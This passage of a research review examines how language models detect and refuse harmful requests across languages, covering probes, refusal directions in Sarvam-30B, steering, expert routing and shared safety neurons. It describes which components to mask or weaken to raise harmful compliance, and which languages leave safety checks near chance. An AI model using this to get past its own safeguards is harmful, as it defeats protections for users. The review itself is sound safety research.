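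However, when Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs in three of the models, the probes recovered the distinction from the activations, along directions that the easy prompts had not revealed. Researchers have also used matched pairs with Sarvam-30B and, in the Minionese study, with code-switched prompts.

### Hard negatives in nine more languages

Balani and Panda asked whether hard negatives do more damage in low-resource languages. They trained logistic regression probes on English activations and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. In the hard condition, both came from XSTest. The table gives the probes' AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

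| Language | Resource tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
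| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, the mean drop from the easy to the hard condition was 0.017 for high-resource languages, 0.042 for medium-resource ones and 0.276 for low-resource ones. For Amharic in the hard condition, the 95% confidence interval is 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may do no better than guessing.

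Balani and Panda seem to misdescribe their data. They write that their 200 harmful prompts are XSTest's contrast set, which they describe as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". In XSTest, the 200 contrast prompts are unsafe and the other 250 are safe. A probe could hardly have told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.997 in English if both were safe, and the numbers of prompts match the correct assignment, so the error is probably only in the wording.

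A more serious problem is that the two conditions differ in more than the negatives. The harmful prompts also change, from AdvBench to XSTest, and so does the probe's training data. Each condition also uses the layer that works best for it in English, which is layer 13 for easy prompts and layer 23 for hard ones in Qwen, and layers 3 and 20 in Aya. Some of the drop could come from reading a later layer, where activations may be more specific to each language. Reporting both conditions at the same layers would show how much of the drop comes from this difference.

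The test prompts are also translations of the prompts Balani and Panda used to train the probe. With 450 prompts and over 3,500 dimensions, a probe can partly memorize individual prompts. If the French version of a question has nearly the same activation as the English one, the probe may classify it correctly because it memorized the English version. This would help less in Amharic, where the activations are presumably less similar to the English ones. The French results may therefore slightly overstate how well the probe transfers, and part of the decline across tiers may reflect how well a model matches translations in general. Testing each language on prompts whose English versions were not used in training would remove this problem.

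### Translation quality and tokenizer fertility

Bad translations could produce the same pattern. If a harmful request becomes harmless nonsense in Amharic, the model is right not to treat it as harmful. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

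Amharic had the lowest chrF score, 55.5, and without it the correlation between chrF and the drop was no longer significant in Qwen. Telugu (68.6), Arabic (67.7) and Vietnamese (67.6) had nearly the same chrF, but their drops in Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Translation quality as measured by chrF therefore can't explain why Telugu's drop is so much larger.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether translating a text back into its original language is a good test of translation quality. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, found it a poor predictor. *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) found the opposite for modern neural systems and attributed the earlier result to older systems copying words they couldn't translate. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also cites evidence that round-trip scores agree with human ratings, but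 notes that errors in the two directions can cancel out.

Translation errors that cancel out when the text is translated back are a particular concern with XSTest, because many of its safe prompts depend on figures of speech or English words with two meanings, such as "kill time" or killing a Python process. A system might translate "kill time" word for word into Telugu, where the phrase may suggest violence or mean nothing. Translating it back word for word would restore the English exactly and give a perfect chrF score. The Telugu prompt would still be labelled safe, although it would no longer be clearly harmless. Average chrF is hardly affected by such errors, since one wrong word can change whether a prompt is safe while leaving most characters the same. Native speakers would have to check the translations.

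Balani and Panda also considered tokenization, using a version of fertility, which measures how finely a tokenizer splits text. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) defines fertility as the average number of tokens per word of the text, but Balani and Panda count tokens per word of the English original. If a six-word English question becomes four Telugu words and the tokenizer splits these into 24 tokens, the standard fertility is 6 and theirs is 4. Their version is reasonable for comparing how many tokens the same content needs in different languages, but its values aren't comparable with fertility figures from other papers. In Qwen, their measure ranges from 1.07 for Mandarin to 8.19 for Telugu.

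To separate these influences, they computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities vary together after removing the linear effect of others.

| Correlation with the drop in AUROC | Controlling for | Qwen | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource tier | chrF | 0.695 (p = 0.038) | 0.709 (p = 0.032) |
| Resource tier | chrF and fertility | 0.280 (p = 0.465) | 0.419 (p = 0.261) |
| Fertility | chrF and resource tier | 0.558 (p = 0.118) | 0.547 (p = 0.128) |

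Resource tier is a significant predictor after controlling for chrF, but neither tier nor fertility is significant when both are included. The data can't show which of the two matters, because there are only nine languages and the low-resource ones tend to have high fertility. Hindi is some evidence that fertility isn't the whole explanation. In Qwen, Hindi needs slightly more tokens per English word than Amharic (5.34 against 5.16), but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic.

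If splitting words into many tokens does weaken the harm signal, romanized and code-switched text could be affected even when both languages are well resourced. Balani and Panda suggest retraining tokenizers to test whether lower fertility (fewer tokens per word) reduces the drop.

### Culturally localized prompts

Translated prompts may also miss the harmful requests that people actually write. Oppong and colleagues took questions from an English safety dataset and had native speakers correct machine translations of them into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They then rewrote each question to suit local usage and culture.

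Localizing the prompts made little difference to their scores along the English refusal direction. At layer 16, the average scores of localized prompts and literal translations differed by at most about 3% of the gap between harmful and harmless English prompts. This comparison is fairly robust because it doesn't involve harmless prompts. The average probability that the models would begin a standard refusal was also similar, at 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localized ones.

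Neuwinger and colleagues found something similar in model behaviour. Seven of the eight models in their main comparison gave unsafe answers slightly less often to prompts with local names and groups than to plain translations, although the researchers could only localize prompts where a local reference fitted. On average, language seems to be a bigger obstacle than cultural context.

The negatives that Oppong and colleagues used are even easier than those of Aziz and colleagues, and they differ between languages. The harmless English prompts come from a prompt safety dataset, the Twi ones from a parallel text collection, and the rest from general instruction data. The harmful–harmless difference therefore reflects a different change in topic and style in Twi than in English. This could explain part of the very low similarity between the English direction and those in the four African languages.

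Oppong and colleagues' main example of a model that understands a harmful request but doesn't refuse it is a Swahili reply in which Mistral complied. But the native speaker who commented on that example noted that Mistral failed to understand one version of the prompt and only partly understood the other. Qwen2.5 mistook a Twi question for Wolof and answered in French. At least some of these failures look like comprehension problems.

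### Reading only the last token

All three studies read a single activation at the end of the prompt. Balani and Panda say that their probe targets harmfulness, not refusal. However, they took the last token after applying the chat template, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that position track whether the model will refuse. Qwen refuses almost nothing in Amharic, so a weak signal in Amharic might show only that the model won't refuse. The harm could still be readable at the last token of the request itself.

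Llorente-Saguer measured how much the position matters by comparing two harmfulness directions in four small models, using English prompts. One direction came from the last token of the template, and the other from max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each activation entry across all the prompt's tokens. The directions were 73° apart, even though each gave an AUROC of at least 0.91 on the activations used to find the other. Two researchers could therefore each find a good "harmfulness direction" in the same model and layer while measuring mostly different things.

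A signal of harm can also fade before the end of a prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the final token of plain English prompts. The probes caught about 95% of harmful requests but missed many of the same requests when they were part of a longer text. Whenever Doda could locate the original request inside a missed prompt, the same probe detected it there.

Flagging a prompt when any token scores high doesn't solve the problem, because it also flagged every safe XSTest prompt. A statistical model of how the activations change from token to token did better, catching at least 90% of the prompts that the final-token probes had missed and wrongly flagging between 6% and 15% of the safe ones.

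In a code-switched request, the words that make it harmful may come early in one language, while the request ends in another. Doda's results suggest reading such prompts at several positions, especially at the end and around each language switch, before concluding that a model has missed the harm.

### How far both results can be true

Aziz and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Balani and Panda, but the two teams agree on most of the facts. Both found that a direction or probe derived from well-resourced languages separates harmful prompts from unrelated harmless ones almost everywhere. Balani and Panda accept that the gate improves refusals, but argue that it may rely on a weak signal.

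A rough calculation shows what a weak signal can do. Suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and that the averages lie d standard deviations apart. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

and a threshold halfway between the averages catches a share Φ(d / 2) of the harmful prompts. It wrongly flags the remaining share, 1 − Φ(d / 2), of the harmless ones. For Balani and Panda's results in Qwen, this gives:

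| Language and negatives | AUROC | d | Harmful caught | Harmless wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, easy | 0.991 | 3.35 | 95% | 5% |
| Swahili, hard | 0.786 | 1.12 | 71% | 29% |
| Amharic, easy | 0.977 | 2.82 | 92% | 8% |
| Amharic, hard | 0.561 | 0.22 | 54% | 46% |

As Aziz and colleagues claim, resetting the threshold is enough to make a good detector in both languages when the negatives are easy. With hard negatives, the detector is still somewhat useful in Swahili, but it would block more than a quarter of the harmless questions that sound dangerous. In Amharic, it would be close to useless with hard negatives. Most everyday questions are more like Alpaca than XSTest, so the gate could work well for ordinary users and still fail people with legitimate questions about sensitive topics. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals of harmless prompts only on Alpaca, so their 12.7%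 figure may be much too low for such questions.

Their stronger claims are harder to reconcile. Aziz and colleagues have shown that some information about harm is present in low-resource languages, but not that it is as good as in English. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation itself degrades, but they tested only probes trained on English. Schwarz's results suggest that a probe trained on hard negatives in Telugu or Amharic might find a distinction that the English probe misses. If that probe also failed, that would be much better evidence that the model doesn't represent the difference well.

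Such a test needs hard negatives that still work in the target language. Neuwinger and colleagues replace the harmful words of a prompt with a blank, translate the rest, and then fill the blank with harmful or harmless content written in the target language. This avoids most of the problem with English idioms. But human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, and when they disagreed it was often because the prompt still seemed harmful to them, so the pairs would need checking.

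For mixed-language prompts, the harmless prompt in each pair would also have to mix the same languages in the same proportions. Otherwise a probe could reach a high AUROC by detecting how much of the prompt is in English.

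## Sarvam-30B: shared detection of harm, language-specific refusal

Sarvam-30B is an open-weight model for English and the major Indian languages, and it writes out its reasoning before it replies. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) traced harmful requests through the model from prompt to refusal. They conclude that it detects harm in much the same way in six languages, and that the failures arise between detecting the harm and writing the refusal.

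Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. In all but the first of its 19 layers, a router sends each token to 6 of 128 experts.

Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Every prompt is in a single language. The paper gives no refusal rates by language for Sarvam-30B, so it is unclear how much refusal differs between languages.

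### One harmfulness direction for six languages

A probe identified a prompt's language from the activations with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. Chance accuracy is 17%, so the middle layers still contain some information about the language, but much less than the layers on either side.

At layer 11, Kompella and Mahajan computed a harmfulness direction for each language from the difference between the harmful prompts and their harmless partners. The cosine similarity between these directions averaged 0.95 for pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 for English paired with an Indian language. Oppong and colleagues had found values near zero for most of their African languages, but they used unrelated harmless texts that differed from one language to the next. Kompella and Mahajan used translations of the same harmless prompts.

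Comparing matched pairs partly addresses the objection that such directions pick up topic and style instead of harm, but it doesn't measure how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts. In the English pairs Schwarz tested, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner 83% to 93% of the time. Yet even thresholds refitted on matched pairs misclassified 23% to 33% of requests.

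Using translations of the same 100 pairs also makes high cosines more likely. If the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones in some way other than harmfulness, that difference will appear in all six languages. Computing the English direction from half of the pairs and the Hindi direction from the other half would show how much of the similarity depends on these particular requests.

The directions are parallel but differ in length. Before scaling, the English difference has a length of 37.4 and the Indian-language ones between 22 and 25, or roughly 60% to 67% of the English length. A harmfulness probe was also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Kompella and Mahajan acknowledge this advantage but write that the refusal gap "is not a detection failure". A safer conclusion is that the model detects harm in all six languages but represents it more weakly in the five Indian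 ones, which could contribute to the missing refusals.

They also applied the logit lens while the model was answering in Indian languages, and found English words such as "harmful" and "unfortunately" by layer 9. These words may appear because the model is about to reason in English, which is a simpler explanation than English acting as a pivot language. Between 90% and 95% of the model's reasoning is in basic Latin characters, even when the prompt is in an Indian language.

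### A separate change in the late layers

To find the refusal direction, Kompella and Mahajan compared the model's activations in replies that refused and replies that complied, at the point where the model gives its verdict. At layer 11, the cosine between this direction and the harmfulness direction was only 0.04 in English and at most 0.15 in the other languages. The length of the difference between refusing and complying activations grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Some of that growth may be unrelated to refusal, since activations in layer 18 are unusually large in general.

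The low cosines extend the result of Zhao and colleagues, who found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in English. But Reblitz-Richardson gives a reason not to rely on cosines alone. In four other models, activations at the token just before the reply varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 30 at tokens within the request. A direction from the request and one from the token before the reply are therefore likely to have a low cosine whether or not one influences the other. Later layers can also read a signal along one direction and write their output along another.

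In Sarvam-30B, the harmfulness score is somewhat related to refusal. At layer 9, refusals and compliant replies were 0.95 standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. If both groups are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75.

### Do different experts handle harm in different languages?

For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a prompt was harmful. They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share six experts have an index of

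6 / (10 + 10 − 6) = 6/14 ≈ 0.43

This was the average overlap between English and the Indian languages at layer 11. At layer 18 the average was 0.03, no more than chance. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the model handles a shared harm signal with different experts in each language, so that refusal can fail in one language and work in another.

Routing also differs by language when the text is harmless. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on translated passages and found that routing was most similar across languages in the middle layers and diverged in the early and late layers. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

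Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, blocked the language-specific experts in that model to test what they do. Blocking Bengali experts in the early layers cut accuracy on a set of maths problems in Bengali from 84.8% to 53.6%. Blocking them in the late layers cut it to 72.4%, and blocking them in the middle layers barely changed it (84.0%). Early blocking damaged the model's understanding of the prompt, while late blocking made it mix languages in its replies. The late split in Sarvam-30B could therefore be mostly about producing text in a particular language.

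Kompella and Mahajan have some evidence that the split is specific to harm. When they ranked experts by how well their use tracked the category of harm, the overlap at layer 18 was still 0.117, about three times the chance level. But if the use of late experts hardly depends on whether a prompt is harmful, the top-ten lists will be mostly noise and overlap only by chance. Comparing two English lists made from different halves of the prompts would test this. If those lists didn't match either, a mismatch between English and Hindi would be only weak evidence of a split.

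It is also unclear how the routing of a Hindi prompt would affect the final decision, because most of the model's reasoning after the prompt is in Latin script. Kompella and Mahajan call language-specific routing only a "candidate mechanism" and did not test it by changing the routing.

### One push and repeated pushes

If the harm signal alone determined refusal, strengthening that signal in the middle layers should make a refusal more likely at the output. Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 during a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, and used the logit lens to track the probability of a refusal word through the later layers.

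| Layer | Change in log-probability | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 | 5.5 |
| 12 | +1.62 | 5.1 |
| 14 | +0.62 | 1.9 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 | 0.27 |

The effect had disappeared by the time the signal reached the output. However, adding the same direction at every token the model generated restored refusal for 65% of the harmful prompts in Indian languages that it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%). The model wrongly refused 4% of the harmless prompts. A random direction of the same length restored refusal in about 13% of the harmful cases.

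The contrast between 65% and 4% is the study's best evidence that the model recognises harm in requests it still answers. The push was the same size for both groups, so the harmful prompts must already have been closer to a refusal than harmless prompts on similar topics. The harm signal may be too weak to trigger a refusal, or it may be strong enough but poorly connected to refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan infer that the model builds up a refusal as it generates text, rather than settling on one in a single pass. However, one of their two tests measures the next word, while the other measures the finished reply. Without any push, the log-probability of the refusal word at the output was −38.4, so the model was very unlikely to write it next. A reasoning model normally writes its reasoning first, so a single push has little chance of producing an immediate refusal. A fairer comparison would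 be to push once, let the model write its full reply, and count the refusals.

The repeated push worked best in early and middle layers. It restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. These figures are rough, since the main experiment gave 65% for the same push at layer 10. Kompella and Mahajan read the drop as a sign that whether the model refuses is settled around layers 11 and 12. The drop may also occur because activations get longer with depth, as they usually do in transformers, so a push of fixed length has less effect in later layers.

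### Refusal in other reasoning models

Other studies, which did not compare languages, support the idea that a reasoning model's refusal can be determined while it writes. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) had four open models produce five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each trace. Replies from the same trace agreed more than replies from different traces, so the outcome was not fixed before the reasoning began.

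Models seem to differ in how early they decide whether to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined prompts where the choice of reasoning trace mattered most. On these prompts, a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had often decided by the end of its first sentence, while GPT-OSS-20B decided more gradually. In a small test, Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an analysis that presented a harmless request as harmful, and the model refused in all seven cases.

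A model's tendency to refuse can also fall just before it answers. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal at each token in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score stayed high during the reasoning until it dropped sharply at the final tokens. If the same happened with a mixed-language prompt, a researcher who measured the score only at the end of the prompt would miss the drop.

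Sarvam-30B also has a mode without reasoning, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Repeating the experiments in that mode would test more directly how much of the result depends on the written reasoning, because the model's parameters and training would be the same.

### The last layer, and a second model

Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each part of Sarvam-30B contributes to a refusal word's logit by multiplying the part's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with that activation. Two contributions stood out, both in the last layer, where the experts pushed towards refusal (+9.5) and attention pushed against it (−8.9).

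Halving the attention update in that layer restored refusal for 54% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered, and the model refused only 1 of 35 harmless prompts. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 9% on ordinary text. Cutting the update to a quarter of its original size restored fewer refusals (37%) and nearly doubled perplexity, so attention in this layer does more than suppress refusal. Yin and colleagues likewise found a small set of attention heads in deeper layers that suppress refusal, and turning off some of them brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

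Parts of the account hold in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English. The overlap between harm-related experts again peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance at the output. Late experts pushed towards refusal, and attention in a somewhat earlier layer pushed against it equally strongly. But amplifying the experts raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points before the text broke down, and the paper doesn't report whether weakening attention restored any refusals. Kompella and Mahajan treat the near-zero cosine similarity between harmfulness and refusal as specific to Sarvam-30B. They also ran Qwen without reasoning, so their claim about generation is based on one model.

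### From Indian languages to mixed prompts

Sarvam-30B is a favourable case for shared detection. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that a substantial share of the pretraining budget went to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, and that safety training covered risks specific to India. The tokenizer also splits Indian words into fewer pieces than those of other open models. Hindi is a medium-resource language even in general-purpose models, and Balani and Panda's English-trained probes worked well on it but failed on Amharic. A shared direction in Sarvam-30B is therefore weak evidence that one exists for languages with very little training text.

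As with parallel refusal directions, either language's harmfulness direction should give a usable score for a request that mixes Hindi and English, but we can't infer from this how high the score would be.

Sarvam-30B's tendency to reason in Latin script is one indirect link to mixed-language input. When the model answers a Hindi prompt, its context soon contains both Hindi and, it seems, English. The context is therefore already mixed when the model refuses or complies, even though the harmful request is entirely in Hindi.

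## Safety neurons and features shared between languages

A model can have parallel refusal directions in English and Korean but compute them with different neurons or features, since many combinations of these units can produce the same direction in the residual stream. This matters for mixed prompts because a half-Korean request might activate only some of the units that either language activates on its own.

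Researchers have looked for two kinds of units shared between languages: neurons, which are parts of the model itself, and features, which a second network extracts from the model's activations. Each prompt in these experiments was in a single language, except in one small test on harmless code-switched sentences.

### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They count every language except English, including Chinese, as less-resourced. They define a neuron as one row or column of the weight matrices in a layer's attention part. To measure a neuron's importance for a text, they switched the neuron off and recorded how far the model's output vector moved.

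They averaged this over 802 harmful requests with refusals and over 1,000 harmless requests with normal answers. In each layer, they took the top 3% of neurons for the harmful set and removed any that were also in the top 3% for the harmless set. The remaining neurons are the language's safety neurons, and those also on the English list are its shared safety neurons.

The shared neurons make up less than 0.3% of all neurons, but this follows largely from the procedure. The two top-3% lists overlap by at least 90.8% in every language, so if they are equally long, the subtraction leaves at most

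3% × (1 − 0.908) ≈ 0.28%

even before the comparison with English. The small share therefore says little about how concentrated safety is in the model.

Masking the neurons (switching them off while the model runs) is a better test. The table shows how often harmful prompts in the less-resourced languages led to harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o. AdvBench-x is a translated version of AdvBench, and MultiJail is another multilingual set of harmful prompts.

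| Model and prompts | No masking | Random neurons masked | Shared safety neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |

The shared neurons clearly contribute to safe behaviour in these languages, but masking them raised the rate by 6 to 12 points, compared with 26 to 37 points when all of a language's safety neurons were masked. Zhang and colleagues call the two effects comparable, which their figures don't support.

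A useful control is to mask only the language-specific neurons. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports this test for models that accept images as well as text. Masking the shared neurons substantially increased harmful answers in all ten languages, while masking the language-specific neurons made little difference.

### A larger effect from MLP neurons

*Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in the layers' MLPs. The researchers compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts in six languages, listed the 5,000 neurons that best distinguished the two in each language, and kept those on all six lists. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

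About 21% of the neurons on each list appeared on all six lists in Qwen3-8B, and about 27% did in Llama-3.1-8B. Each list covers less than 0.6% of the model's neurons, so six unrelated lists would have almost no neurons in common. However, the prompts were translations of one another, so neurons that respond to a recurring topic would also appear on every list.

Masking the shared neurons raised harmful answers from 16% to 69% in Qwen and from 27% to 72% in Llama, around 90% of the effect of masking a language's full list. This effect may not be due to the sharing itself, because a neuron that makes all six lists probably ranks high on each of them, and masking an equal number of top-ranked neurons from one language might raise harmful answers as much. Being shared seems to help a little in training. Updating only the shared neurons lowered Qwen's rate of harmful answers to 7.5%, compared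 with 8.3% when the same number of English safety neurons were updated. In Llama, the rates were 5.3% and 6.8%.

The two studies may also have found neurons with different functions. Zhang and colleagues measured importance on texts that already contained refusals, so their neurons could be involved in writing a refusal. Xie and colleagues used only prompts, so their neurons should be more closely tied to recognizing harm. Masking either kind could stop a model from refusing, but one could tell them apart by checking whether a harmfulness probe still works while the neurons are masked.

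### Training only the safety neurons

If languages share safety neurons, strengthening those neurons should make a model safer in each of the languages. Zhang and colleagues trained only the model's English safety neurons, using the 802 harmful requests paired with refusals, in English and in translation.

On MultiJail, the rate of harmful answers fell from 31.5% to 2.2% in Llama, from 19.9% to 8.8% in Qwen and from 10.9% to 1.6% in Gemma-2-9B. Training the same number of random neurons left the rates at 13.1%, 19.5% and 5.1%, so the choice of neurons matters. Scores on general knowledge and maths, measured only in Qwen and Gemma, hardly changed. Even without Bengali in the training data, Llama's rate of harmful answers to Bengali prompts fell from 66% to 13% on one set of prompts and from 73% to 15% on the other.

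It is less certain that they trained only safety neurons. The training updated 0.51% of Llama's parameters. Attention weights are about a sixth of the model, so the top 3% of them would be roughly 0.5% of all parameters. Removing the neurons that also matter for harmless requests should have left less than a tenth of that, so they may have trained the whole top 3%.

Training on English data alone reduced harmful answers in Llama, but in Gemma it raised their rate from 7.8% to 42.9% on AdvBench-x.

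### Pathways between neurons

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that lists of separate neurons don't explain how a safety signal travels through a model. The paper follows up on the shared-neuron study and involves some of the same researchers. The researchers identified safety neurons in the MLP layers for ten languages and looked for links between neurons in adjacent layers.

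They used two criteria and accepted a link that met either one:

- The two neurons tend to be active together, and more so on harmful requests than on harmless ones.
- Setting the first neuron to its average activity on harmless requests changes the second neuron, and clearly more than the same operation on a random neuron does.

The links for a language form its safety pathways, and those it shares with English are the shared pathways. Masking the shared pathways raised the rate of harmful answers to AdvBench-x prompts from 31% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Masking random pathways of the same size had almost no effect.

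In Qwen, masking a language's full pathways, including the shared ones, had a smaller effect (83%) than masking the shared pathways alone. Masking more neurons can therefore do less damage, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much of a model's safety depends on the shared pathways.

It is unclear how much identifying the links between safety neurons helps beyond identifying the neurons themselves. In Gemma-2-9B, training only the neurons on the pathways reduced harmful answers on MultiJail to 2.3%, and training all the safety neurons reduced them to 2.9%. The difference was much larger in Qwen, where the rates were 8.3% and 23.7%. But the paper gives Qwen's rate before training as 15.2% in this comparison and 28.1% in another, so the Qwen result is hard to interpret.

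Miao and colleagues also derive a condition for safety training in English to help another language. Let g_E and g_L be the gradients of the training loss for English and for the other language, restricted to the parameters of the shared pathways. If α is the weight of the other language in the training data and η the size of a small training step, that language's loss changes by approximately

−η (g_E · g_L + α |g_L|²)

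The first term is the contribution of the English data. It reduces the loss only if the two gradients point in similar directions, which shared neurons do not guarantee. The second term comes from training directly on the other language and always reduces the loss. An improvement in a language that was in the training data is therefore weak evidence of sharing.

Training on English alone sets α to zero and isolates the first term. In this study, it reduced Gemma's average rate on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw an increase from 10.9% to 23.5%. The gradients may align better in MLP neurons than in attention neurons, which could explain the difference, but the two teams also used different training settings.

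Miao and colleagues suggest that harmful requests in less-resourced languages often fail to reach the pathways that produce refusals. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, report something similar for models that reason before they reply. They took prompts in six languages and replaced the model's reasoning with its reasoning for the English version of each prompt. The rate of harmful answers barely changed, going from 16.1% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 8.4% to 8.0% in a Gemma 4 model. Worse reasoning therefore doesn't explain the higher rates outside English. As in Sarvam-30B, at least part of the problem seems to arise after the model has recognised the harm.

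### Features and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature in this activation, and b is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, provides about 65,000 features for each layer of Qwen3-8B, and only 50 or 100 of them are active at a time.

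Some features correspond to specific languages. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen Team found that a Chinese feature was strongly active, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports that such features are mostly in the middle and late layers.

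In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested language features on mixed text. They took short sentences that end in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation into another language. When a French or Korean noun followed Spanish words, the Spanish feature was more active on it than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean. They used only five sentences per language, but the pattern was similar in other languages.

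Language features therefore respond to the surrounding text as well as to the word itself. If a model's safety features depend on its language features, mixing languages could change both.

### Safety features and language identity

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, measured how closely the two are related in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They translated risky questions about technology from English into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Three language models judged whether each reply was harmful.

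For each language and layer, they read the activation at the last token of the prompt and selected three sets of five features:

- harm features, which are more active when the reply turns out to be harmful
- harmless features, which are more active when it turns out to be safe
- language features, which are more active for that language than for the other seven

They compared sets in two ways. The Jaccard index counts features that appear in both sets. Decoder similarity also counts features that are similar but not identical. For each feature in one set, it takes the highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other set, and it averages the five values.

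In the late layers, where the harm features predict the reply best, the average decoder similarity between harm and language features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. The highest value was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen. In Gemma, the late-layer values were 0.08 to 0.13, and six of the eight languages had no features that were also harm features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that safety and language are entangled in Llama and Qwen but largely separate in Gemma.

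With sets of only five, a single feature has a large influence. Suppose that one harm feature is also a language feature and the other four have a best cosine of 0.1. The decoder similarity is

(1 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.28

which is close to the average for Llama. A typical value could therefore come from one shared feature, with the rest of the model's safety features unrelated to language. Repeating the analysis with the top 50 would show whether the entanglement is widespread.

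The contrast with Gemma is also uncertain, because some of it could come from differences between the autoencoders. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen, partly on chat data. For Gemma, they used other researchers' autoencoders, which had a smaller dictionary and were trained on the base model.

### Sharing between languages by depth

The same two measures can compare harm features between languages, such as Arabic and Russian. Languages shared almost no features in the early layers. In Llama and Gemma, sharing was highest in the middle layers, which fits the evidence from the logit lens and from expert routing in Sarvam-30B. Most of this sharing therefore happens before the late layers, where the safety features predict replies best. In Qwen, sharing kept rising until the late layers, where decoder similarity between Arabic and Russian harm features reached 0.68.

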